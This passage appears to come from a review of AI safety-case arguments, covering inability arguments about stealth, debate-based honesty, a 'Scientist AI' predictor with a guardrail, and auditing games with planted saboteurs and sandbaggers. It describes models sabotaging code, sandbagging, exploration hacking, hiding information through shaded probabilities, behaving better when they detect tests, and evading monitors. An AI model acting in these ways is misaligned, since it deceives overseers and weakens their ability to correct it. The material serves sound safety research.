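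A case that the reviewers mention only in an appendix fits the narrower claim better. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, far above the reviewers' threshold, on unauthorised trades that one of its traders had deliberately made and concealed. To make the premise testable, DeepMind would have to define "top human-level" stealth independently of the outcome. If the term just means stealthy enough to succeed, DeepMind could reply that the trader must have been one of the few people able to get past the bank's controls, and no case could ever count against the premise.

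The evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness is also weaker than the phrase "expert consensus" suggests. DeepMind cites a 2022 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers agree that Cotra's report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but the report doesn't establish how much. Ngo and colleagues describe failures that don't require awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its developers score it.

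An agent's surroundings can also make up for abilities the model lacks. Its instructions may describe how the company's monitoring works, so it doesn't have to find out. The software around it may split a job into small steps that each look harmless to a monitor. In the backup example, the password somebody left in a file helps the coding agent in the same way.

The reviewers worked out several routes to severe harm in which stealth and awareness would help but aren't necessary. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to systems close to those that customers use. The assistant changes some settings and describes the change plausibly, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves it without noticing the added risk. When load varies normally, the settings cause an outage across a cloud service that hospitals and airlines depend on. The reviewers consider this moderately plausible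 if the company has no further safeguards. They based that judgement on group discussion rather than measurement, but the route is close to what happened at CrowdStrike.

### Does stealth mean the same thing in people and AI systems?

DeepMind's comparison with employees also relies on a bridge assumption that the RobotCorp study calls "property equivalence". The term covers two closely related assumptions, that stealth in people is equivalent to stealth in AI systems and that oversight that works on people is equally effective on AI systems. DeepMind needs both to get from "only the stealthiest people could do this" to "only a model as stealthy as those people could do this".

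Barrett and colleagues list property equivalence as an unvalidated assumption, after considering whether it might still be true enough for the decision, which would make it what Elgin calls a "felicitous falsehood." They tested four candidates for this status from DeepMind's argument and accepted none. Three lacked sufficient evidence, and the researchers had already replaced the fourth.

An AI agent could do badly on tests of human-style concealment and still get harmful changes approved. An employee who sabotages a program has to act normally around colleagues and can write only so much code in a day. An AI agent can produce more changes than anyone can read closely, and it can spread a harmful function over several of them so that none looks suspicious alone. It might write code that its reviewers can't fully understand. It might also use strategies that no person would, in which case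 the best human performance isn't a meaningful threshold.

The comparison can also be wrong in the other direction, because an AI system might need more stealth than a person to achieve the same result, at least if somebody looks at the records of what it does. A company can record every command that an agent runs, read its written reasoning and put it through the same situation a thousand times, which no employer can do to a member of staff. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more, and this is the trouble with property equivalence.

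Barrett and colleagues dropped the oversight part of the assumption because it didn't specify any quantity, so no measurement could count for or against it. They concluded that it gave RobotCorp's safety case no real support. They replaced it with a claim about detection, which RobotCorp would test by planting harmful changes in its code, written as if by an attacker at least as skilled as its best reviewer. Its checks would have to catch at least a stated share of these changes without too many false alarms. RobotCorp is fictional and nobody has gathered this evidence, but an experiment could disprove the new claim.

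### Is it really an inability argument?

DeepMind's argument depends on oversight as well as on the model's abilities. The model needs top human-level stealth only if the company watches it closely enough that lesser stealth would fail. A control argument relies on outside measures like this oversight to keep a system safe even if it is capable and misaligned. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that DeepMind's inability argument is a control argument.

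This matters to anyone who uses the model outside DeepMind. RobotCorp would receive the model but not DeepMind's code reviewers, monitors or access rules. DeepMind's claim also concerns severe harm, which the reviewers set at over $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit is $10 million and no deaths. A model that isn't stealthy enough to cause a billion-dollar disaster at Google may still be stealthy enough to cause a $10 million loss at a company with two code reviewers.

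DeepMind's claim covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If it means all employees, the model might work on Search, Android or Google's cloud service, where a single bad change could affect billions of people. The paper also doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down.

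The coding agent's backup argument has the same weakness. The agent's failure to break into backup systems protects customers only while they have working backups. If the company sells the agent to a firm without backups, the argument fails even though the agent's abilities haven't changed. The company could require customers to keep working backups, but it would then have to check that they do.

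### What DeepMind conceded, and what the reviewers praised

Phuong and colleagues raised many of these doubts themselves. They noted that a model might act too fast for its overseers, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or have some superhuman skill that makes stealth unnecessary. Companies might also oversee AI systems less closely than people, they added, because close oversight is expensive and the systems write so much code. They warned that a model's score could understate its ability if the model was sandbagging, knew it was being tested, or could do better with improved software around it. They described their human comparison data as sparse and noisy, to be taken "with a pinch of salt", and called some of their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

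They still expected the argument to hold for the tested models' immediate successors over the next four months or so. The reviewers criticized them for not estimating how large the acknowledged risks were or explaining why those risks were acceptable. To use a list of doubts, a decision-maker needs some indication of how much each one matters.

The reviewers also praised the argument's clear structure, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release the tests publicly. They found the argument more explicit about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying an advanced model. They considered its gaps typical of the field, and they could find so many partly because DeepMind had published enough to examine.

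In some of their criticism, the reviewers may also have held the paper to a standard it wasn't written to meet. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, and objected that it lacked documents such as a hazard log and a quantified estimate of the remaining risk. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the argument for such a decision or published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's public summary of the model, cites the argument, which suggests that it wasn't only research. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version doesn't report any reply to the criticisms.

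### Has Google renewed the argument for later models?

Google reused the tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the claim that a model needs basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm, but only for harm through the three kinds of sabotage. This more careful wording avoids the objection from accidents. To conclude that the model is safe overall, however, a reader must assume that no other route to severe harm matters.

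Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, although the same report describes five stealth tests. Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the capability levels for misalignment, but it didn't link these tests to explicit criteria for accepting the risk, because it considered the method too new. Google's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* had described the levels as exploratory and for illustration only. Google had therefore published no score at which these tests would have made the release unacceptable.

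Inability is a matter of degree, as the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, illustrates. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on its release, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the category that covers AI research and misalignment, but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant level. Inconsistency can provide protection, but only if somebody notices the failures. Suppose a model can hide an act of sabotage in 1 of every 10 attempts. If its overseers catch the first failure and shut it down, it has a 10% chance of ever succeeding. If nobody notices the failures, the same model has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

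Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) gives stealth and situational awareness a more formal role. It introduces "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe, and one of these levels covers the two abilities. Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model is below all of Google's levels, reasoning that it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This makes the bridge from ability to harm a general rule, which depends on how well Google has listed the ways a model could do harm.

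Before Google releases a model that does reach the level, or puts it to high-risk use internally, the framework requires the company to judge either that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. Google may soon need these alternatives. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop being viable for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve the abilities in question, because an agent that understands its situation and plans well is more useful.

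An argument about tendencies requires different evidence from an argument about abilities. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes simulated audits with Gram, a tool that extends Petri to look for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditor actively tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and then usually behaved more safely, so they could misbehave more often in real use than in the audits.

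## Does honesty make an AI system safe?

An honest AI system can still cause serious harm, so an argument from honesty to safety needs further premises about the system and the setting in which people use it. Suppose the coding agent always says what it believes. It could announce at 3 a.m. that it is about to delete a customer's tables, and delete them before anybody reads the message. It could mistakenly report that a backup exists. It could also tell a thief where the customer keeps its passwords.

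Honesty is still an attractive property to aim for. Inability arguments stop working as models improve, but people could keep using a very capable system if they could rely on what it told them about its work and the risks. Two detailed proposals try to build a safety argument on honesty. In one, a developer trains a system to be honest by having it debate a rival. In the other, a developer trains a predictor whose answers aren't shaped by the effects they would have. Both proposals define honesty unusually and need a bridge assumption to get from honesty to safety.

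### How debate could make a system honest

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent is slightly better at this research than people are, and it might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company can't prevent this simply by rewarding good papers, because its staff can't reliably tell which papers are good.

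In a debate, a second AI system looks for faults in the first one's work, and a person decides who is right. Training rewards both systems according to the verdict. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The first system submits a large change to a program, and the second claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second answers that the servers run a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only a version number instead of thousands of lines of code.

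The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy for both debaters and that training will produce it. Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only its own. If the debaters are honest at every equilibrium of the game, and training has reached one, the system is honest. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) presents this argument as a middle ground between relying only on tests, which can't cover every case, and proving that a model never does anything unsafe, which seems too hard.

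Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. By this definition, a system that is sincerely mistaken is dishonest, and one that deliberately misleads by choosing which truths to state is honest.

### The four claims in the debate argument

The sketch has four main claims. In the table, ε′ is the share of wrong answers at the end of training, and ε is a slightly larger share the developer can accept in use.

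| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The system plays the debate game well: training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A proof that efficient players at equilibrium exist, signs that training has stopped improving them, and evidence that they left no better strategy untried |
| Playing well implies honesty: at any such equilibrium, at most a share ε′ of answers are wrong | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument, and trials showing that the judges rarely make systematic errors |
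| Honesty persists: the share of wrong answers stays below ε in use | Records showing that the developer keeps debating the system's actual work and retrains it often enough |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage requires, and a calculation of how likely the system is to take that many |

The claim that playing debate well implies honesty is hard to check directly, because nobody can compare a superhuman answer with a known truth. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of debate. Doing this would be impractical, so a real debate follows only one line. A game of Go also follows only one possible sequence of moves, but if the players are strong, the result still indicates who had the better position. The developer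 would have to prove that debate nearly matches the imaginary procedure, and then argue that the imaginary procedure finds the truth.

It might not. A debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that judges approve every step of an invalid argument. Human judges may also share biases that no number of debates will cancel out. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, an AI model imitates the human judges, and it might misrepresent them to help the debaters. They suggest ruling this out by testing whether the imitating model can deceive, so their argument from honesty also includes an inability argument.

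### What if a debater holds back during training?

Training can reinforce only the strategies that a model tries. A debater might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its rewards would level off, and the developer would conclude that training had reached an equilibrium. Researchers call this exploration hacking. It resembles sandbagging, except that the model underperforms to influence its own training.

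Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. They suggest freezing one debater and training its rival further. If the rival soon wins much more often, the pair hadn't reached an equilibrium. They also suggest having a trusted model make many attempts at each answer and keeping the best, to estimate how much training should improve the answers. Developers could also test such methods on models deliberately trained to underperform.

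This approach spares the developer from having to define or detect scheming. The developer only has to show that no large reward remains unclaimed. But this helps only if the rewards are right, since a model that explores thoroughly under a biased judge will become very good at exploiting the bias. Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee and call this a major gap.

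Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models fine-tuned to deliberately underperform could resist reinforcement learning. They also found that current frontier models can reason about suppressing their own exploration when they know enough about their training. The fine-tuning results show that resistance is possible, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it.

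### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater can also win with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw takes too much computation to find. Suppose Alice claims that a program is safe and divides the claim into 100 subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, but neither she nor her rival Bob can work out which. In older forms of debate, Bob has to point to the faulty subclaim. He will probably choose the wrong one and lose, even if both of them know that one is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

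In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues expected a forthcoming form of debate to solve this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published it as prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still produces the subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim. In the example, Bob could give every subclaim 99%. Alice can't show that any particular figure is wrong, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. These estimates don't establish a conclusion that needs all 100 subclaims. If the subclaims were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of only about 37%.

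Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results under assumptions about how the problem divides into parts:

- An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can divide the problem into subclaims that she can solve and that form a stable argument.
- An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change its conclusion. A chain of 100 necessary steps may be unstable even if every step is true, because Bob can lower the probability of each step by one percentage point and Alice gains little by contesting any one of them. Debate will then reject a correct answer, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend so precisely on many rough judgements.

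These results strengthen the claim that playing well implies honesty, but they don't fully establish it. The theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so they offer no protection against a bias that judges share. Prover-estimator debate also doesn't penalise a debater for changing the meaning of a word between subclaims. And a theorem about equilibria can't show that training has reached one.

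An earlier preprint of the proof had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others. Three of the co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. A safety case that cited the preprint would have relied on a faulty theorem, however carefully the developer ran the debates.

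The experiments available to Buhl and colleagues in 2025 gave more limited support. Debate generally helped people and language models judge answers more accurately, though not always when there were fewer rounds or when the debaters knew little that the judge didn't. Most of the experiments used one set of reading questions, human debaters and little division into subclaims, so they provide little evidence about whether AI systems trained through long debates on research questions would become honest.

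### How many errors can the setting tolerate?

Even if every part of the debate works, the system will still be wrong some of the time, and a scheming system might be wrong where errors do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about each remaining error and limit the harm by requiring a low-stakes setting, in which a few decisions can cause only a small amount of damage.

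Let ρ be the greatest loss that any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, compared with an aligned system, the total loss would grow no faster than

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first part of the loss per decision shrinks as T grows, because retraining corrects mistakes. The second part stays at ρε′. If a bad decision can cost at most $1,000 and 1 decision in 1,000 is bad, the lasting loss is about $1 per decision, ignoring constant factors. If a bad decision can cost $1 billion, the lasting loss is about $1 million per decision, which makes a system that is honest 99.9% of the time far too dangerous to use.

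To keep the stakes low, the company in the sketch runs its research agent in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time. After the agent sends back a paper, the company resets the data centre. A checking model then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Meanwhile, the company holds debates about the agent's individual actions and retrains the agent on the results, which is meant to keep it honest when its work changes.

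The coding agent works in a high-stakes setting. One command can destroy a customer's records, and retraining the agent the next morning won't bring them back. This undermines two of the claims, because the setting doesn't tolerate errors and retraining comes too late to keep the system honest.

A low average error rate may not rule out sabotage, even in the data centre. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in the same run. If errors occur independently, a run contains about 10, and the chance of 30 or more is roughly 1 in 4 million. But an agent that takes 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others has the same average, and it could sabotage a third of the papers. The developer therefore has to bound the errors in each run, not just the average. Resetting the data centre stops one run from leaving plans for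 the next, but Buhl and colleagues note that an agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might act alike without communicating because they all use the same model.

### Can a system mislead people with true answers?

Limits on wrong answers don't restrict which correct answers a system chooses. Pfau worries that a research assistant could give reasonable answers every time and still steer a project away from a promising line of work, or leave the code open to a later attack. The coding agent could do something similar by recommending only repairs that require the company to give it more permissions. Each recommendation might be sound, but after a year the agent could have access to everything.

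Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a mathematical version of this objection. They study an older form of debate, in which a debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation and its opponent may challenge any report. The judge accepts a report if it is close enough to the truth, so a debater can make its reports slightly too high or too low and still win.

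The pattern of shading can carry information unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shading. A debater that halves its shading would then need four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. They propose that the opponent also check for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This leaves less room for shading, but it gives the judge more work, and the debate could still convey unrelated information.

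The result shows that a debater can have a hidden aim even when the verdicts are correct, but not that the hidden information would cause harm or that training would produce such a debater. It also concerns a different protocol from prover-estimator debate, although a protocol that accepts approximately correct probabilities may well have the same weakness.

Buhl and colleagues accept the general point. They list "From honesty to alignment" among their open problems, and ask how far honest answers lead to good actions in research. They also suggest that people may be less likely to misjudge a severe error than a trivial one, in which case the errors that survive debate would mostly be harmless. An experiment could test this by planting errors of different severity in research papers. They consider the whole argument "not that strong with current techniques".

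### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to build an AI system without goals. They think AI systems acquire unintended goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by earning rewards for the effects of their outputs. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that a statement is true and would have no preferences about what people do with the estimate.

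They call a predictor honest if its probability Q(y | x) for a statement y in a context x approximates the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

The prior P_0 gives the probabilities before any evidence, and updating it on the training data D_n gives the posterior P_n. An honest answer depends only on these, not on the answer's effects. For instance, a doctor whose evidence supports an 80% chance of recovery is honest if she tells the patient 80%, even if the patient dies, but dishonest if she says 90% to keep the patient hopeful.

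To discourage imitation, the developer labels the training data. If a flat-earth society publishes a claim about gravity, the developer labels it as something the society said, not as a fact. The predictor must then estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues state what this labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the effects of using its answers. The predictor is allowed to learn to forecast those effects, but the developer cannot release two versions and keep the one that leads to better outcomes. If the developer later observes what the answers led to, it can use those observations only as ordinary data for a new training run.

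Bengio and colleagues express the same idea as a symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and are equally probable under the prior, the training should treat a predictor and the version with those futures swapped alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to 10 from both sides, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −10. It could still steer the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. The symmetry therefore excludes many kinds of steering but not all.

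### The guardrail and Theorem 5.26

An honest answer can still be harmful, so the design includes a guardrail. The developer describes a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before each answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of an event with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is at least α, a threshold the developer sets.

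A change in log-odds measures a relative change in the odds. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.69 to its log-odds, whether the risk rises from 1 to 2 in a million or from 1 to 2 in a thousand. The absolute increase the guardrail permits therefore depends on how likely H already was.

Let a_H(Q) be the increase in the log-odds of H over the whole deployment, with the guardrail in place, compared with never answering any question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if

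a_H(Q) > A_safe

where A_safe is a limit that the developer chooses. They calculate a_H with the probabilities in P_n, so "dangerous" means dangerous according to the honest posterior, not according to what would actually happen.

Training involves chance, for example in the network's starting values, so a developer could end up with any of many predictors. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that the predictor at training step t is dangerous:

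P(dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into loss bands to define the two factors. Predictors in the same band have about the same training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from P_n overall.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

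The proof is short. At step t, the share of dangerous predictors in a band is at most C_bad times the initial share in that band, and the initial share is at most R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell is 1 in a million and C_bad is 100, the bound is 1 in 10,000. If C_bad is a million, the bound is 1 and the theorem provides no reassurance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

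### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 harmful turns with each of them, and the guardrail would have to judge all 10,000 turns safe. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. Training would have to find one of these rare predictors, and consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favors them, so Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small too.

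The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A predictor uses the same learned parameters for every question, so a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 predictor in 1,000 had that misconception, the share of dangerous predictors could be about 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10^20,000. Shared parameters may help mistakes, as well as good behaviour in tests, carry over to new situations.

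Bengio and colleagues use the chatbot calculation only to convey scale. They don't claim that errors are independent, and the theorem doesn't require them to be. They argue more generally that a broad misconception would raise the training loss and so move the predictor into another band. This is why they require training to include questions about harm. But they concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors raised the training loss only slightly. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare therefore depends on how real networks make mistakes, as well as on combinatorics.

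### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit their conclusion to harm from hidden goals in the predictor. They exclude:

- Honest mistakes: uncoordinated errors that occur because the predictor had too little data or computing power.
- Misuse: harm by people who deliberately use an honest predictor for harmful purposes.
- Hazards that the posterior misses: dangers that the training data don't contain enough information to recognise.

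They also exclude deliberately biased training data, agents built around the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

The coding agent shows how much the last item in the list matters. Suppose the company uses a Scientist AI predictor to approve the agent's commands. No record in the training data connects full disks with deleted tables, so the honest posterior gives the danger a very low probability. The predictor reports that probability accurately, the guardrail approves the command, and the agent deletes the tables, even though the predictor was honest and, by definition, not dangerous.

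Misuse is less clearly excluded, because if H covers the crime, the guardrail can withhold an answer that would help a criminal. But somebody has to describe H in advance. Bengio and colleagues note that a description able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a cruder one is enough for their purposes.

The argument also needs a premise about the guardrail, that a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe, which means that even a perfectly honest predictor with the guardrail must stay within the risk limit over the whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If each answer may raise the log-odds of H by up to 0.01, and the increases are additive, 1,000 answers could raise them by 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000, enough to turn a risk of 1 in a million into about 2 in 100. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and suggest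 giving each deployment a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

### How the authors answer their critics

Some critics expect any capable predictor to learn to influence the world, since it can make its forecasts come true by changing what happens. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training never rewards the predictor for doing so. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder to carry out. This reply is a good answer to the worry that training teaches manipulation directly. The remaining risk is accidental manipulation, which C_bad is supposed to limit.

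Training might accidentally produce a hidden planner inside the network. One reply is that the cause doesn't matter, because a planner would still need a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, and such patterns are rare at every level of loss. This reply depends on how strong the case for rarity is. A planner is also the kind of single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors.

A predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues require it to reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, which people can inspect and which must improve its predictions during training. They admit that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that its statements don't express.

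A more practical objection is that exact Bayesian reasoning is impossible with limited data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues answer that approximation makes the predictor less accurate but doesn't give it a motive to influence the world, and that the guardrail can use wider safety margins when errors are likely. This only partly reassures the coding agent's customers, because an honest error can destroy their data as completely as deliberate sabotage.

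Finally, companies may prefer agents to a system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues would let developers build agents around the predictor, provided the goals are in separate code that people can audit. The theorem doesn't address whether such an agent is safe.

### Does the guarantee only move the danger?

An earlier result by Bengio and others bounds the probability of harm by using the most cautious theory among those that fit the data well. The bound holds only if the true theory is one of the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. A forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that formal guarantees of this kind often shift the danger to whether their own conditions hold. In this case, it argues, checking the condition amounts to checking that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which is what the bound was supposed to provide.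 The note carries little authority, since LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, but readers can judge the argument for themselves.

A theorem that rests on a condition is still useful if the condition is easier to support than the conclusion. The new paper also requires that one of the candidate theories be correct, and defends this requirement by allowing theories of any length in words, mathematics or code. This makes it likely that the candidates include a correct theory, but the predictor may still need far more data than anyone has before it gives that theory much weight.

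The complaint fits Theorem 5.26 better. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the theorem as algebraic once the reader grants the limit on C_bad. The assumption that dangerous predictors are rare and training doesn't make them common is very close to the conclusion that training rarely produces one. The theorem does help by separating the question of how rare dangerous predictors are in the space of networks from the question of whether training makes them common, and researchers can study the two in different ways. But nearly all the support for safety has to come from the answers.

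### Where the two arguments put their bridges

In the debate argument, the step from honesty to safety depends mainly on the setting. Engineers can examine much of that setting before a superhuman system exists. They could hire attackers to smuggle harmful code out of the data centre, or to write false papers that pass the checking debates, and count how many bad actions this takes. The count would be only an estimate, because a more capable agent might need fewer.

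Researchers could also test parts of the step from training to honesty. They could have systems debate about programs with known faults, and record how often the judge reaches the right verdict and whether obfuscated arguments appear. They could also apply a proposed exploration guarantee to models trained to hold back, and see whether it exposes them. Results from programming and mathematics might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, so applying them there would again rely on the bridge from tests to deployment.

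In the Scientist AI argument, the step from honesty to safety depends on the posterior capturing the hazards that matter and on the guardrail keeping the total risk low. Nobody can compute the posterior for realistic data, so researchers would have to study a predictor that approximates it. One early experiment Bengio and colleagues suggest is to retrain an existing language model on labelled data and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. Researchers could also ask such a model whether a claim is true and whether somebody made it, to see if it distinguishes the two.

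It is harder to test whether dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers could train many networks, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but Bengio and colleagues point out that finding none wouldn't confirm it. R_shell also refers to untrained networks, which have random starting values and almost never predict as well as trained ones. Researchers would therefore need special sampling methods to estimate how many of the accurate untrained networks are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues mention candidates from statistical physics but don't report trying them.

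## How can a bridge assumption be tested?

A company can test a bridge assumption by looking at cases where it knows both the test result and whether the agent is safe. It can build agents it knows are unsafe and see whether they pass its tests. It can also predict how often an agent will misbehave in use, release it, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. More runs of the original tests don't help, because they only add evidence that the agent has the property they check for.

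The company with the coding agent could start with a small experiment. An engineer gives a copy of the agent the full-disk fault and runs it through the 3,000 test sessions. If the copy passes them all, the company knows its tests miss this fault, and it can fill some disks and test the copy again.

### Planted faults

Researchers use the same idea in auditing games. One team trains some models to have a fault, and a second team tries to identify which ones. The share of faulty models that the second team misses is an estimate of how often an unsafe model passes the audit. The share of sound models that it flags is the false-alarm rate.

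In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried this on the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

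The audit was much less reliable without the researcher. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores for individual transcripts almost always reflected the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. A company that read only the summaries would have passed the other two saboteurs, so companies have to test an audit in the form they will use.

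The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the result shows only that the audit meets a minimum standard. The sample is also small, and an auditor who notices only half of all saboteurs would still catch three in a row one time in eight. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of saboteurs pass, a company would need to plant 59 saboteurs and catch every one.

Concealed faults are much harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model that passed their audit was a sandbagger.

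The auditors then spent another 80 person-hours with permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it didn't distinguish the two kinds well. A developer making an inability argument may therefore do better to train away any sandbagging and measure the model again than to try to prove there was none.

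*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and gave up to ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate.

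The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it reached 86.6% for one group of models, but the tool barely helped with the hardest group. The success rate also depended on the type of fault. Petri's summaries helped the investigator recognise models that deferred too much to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone), but made it worse at recognising a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 runs, compared with 60). A company that plants only one kind of fault could therefore badly misjudge how good its audit is.

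### Comparing predictions with what happened

A company can also test the assumption that test results carry over to deployment by forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They replayed real conversations, had each new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they counted again in real traffic, using the same AI graders. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

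The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. Over three releases, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast was right about the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it selects because they caused trouble before, cover only some of these categories. In those categories, the test prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replays.

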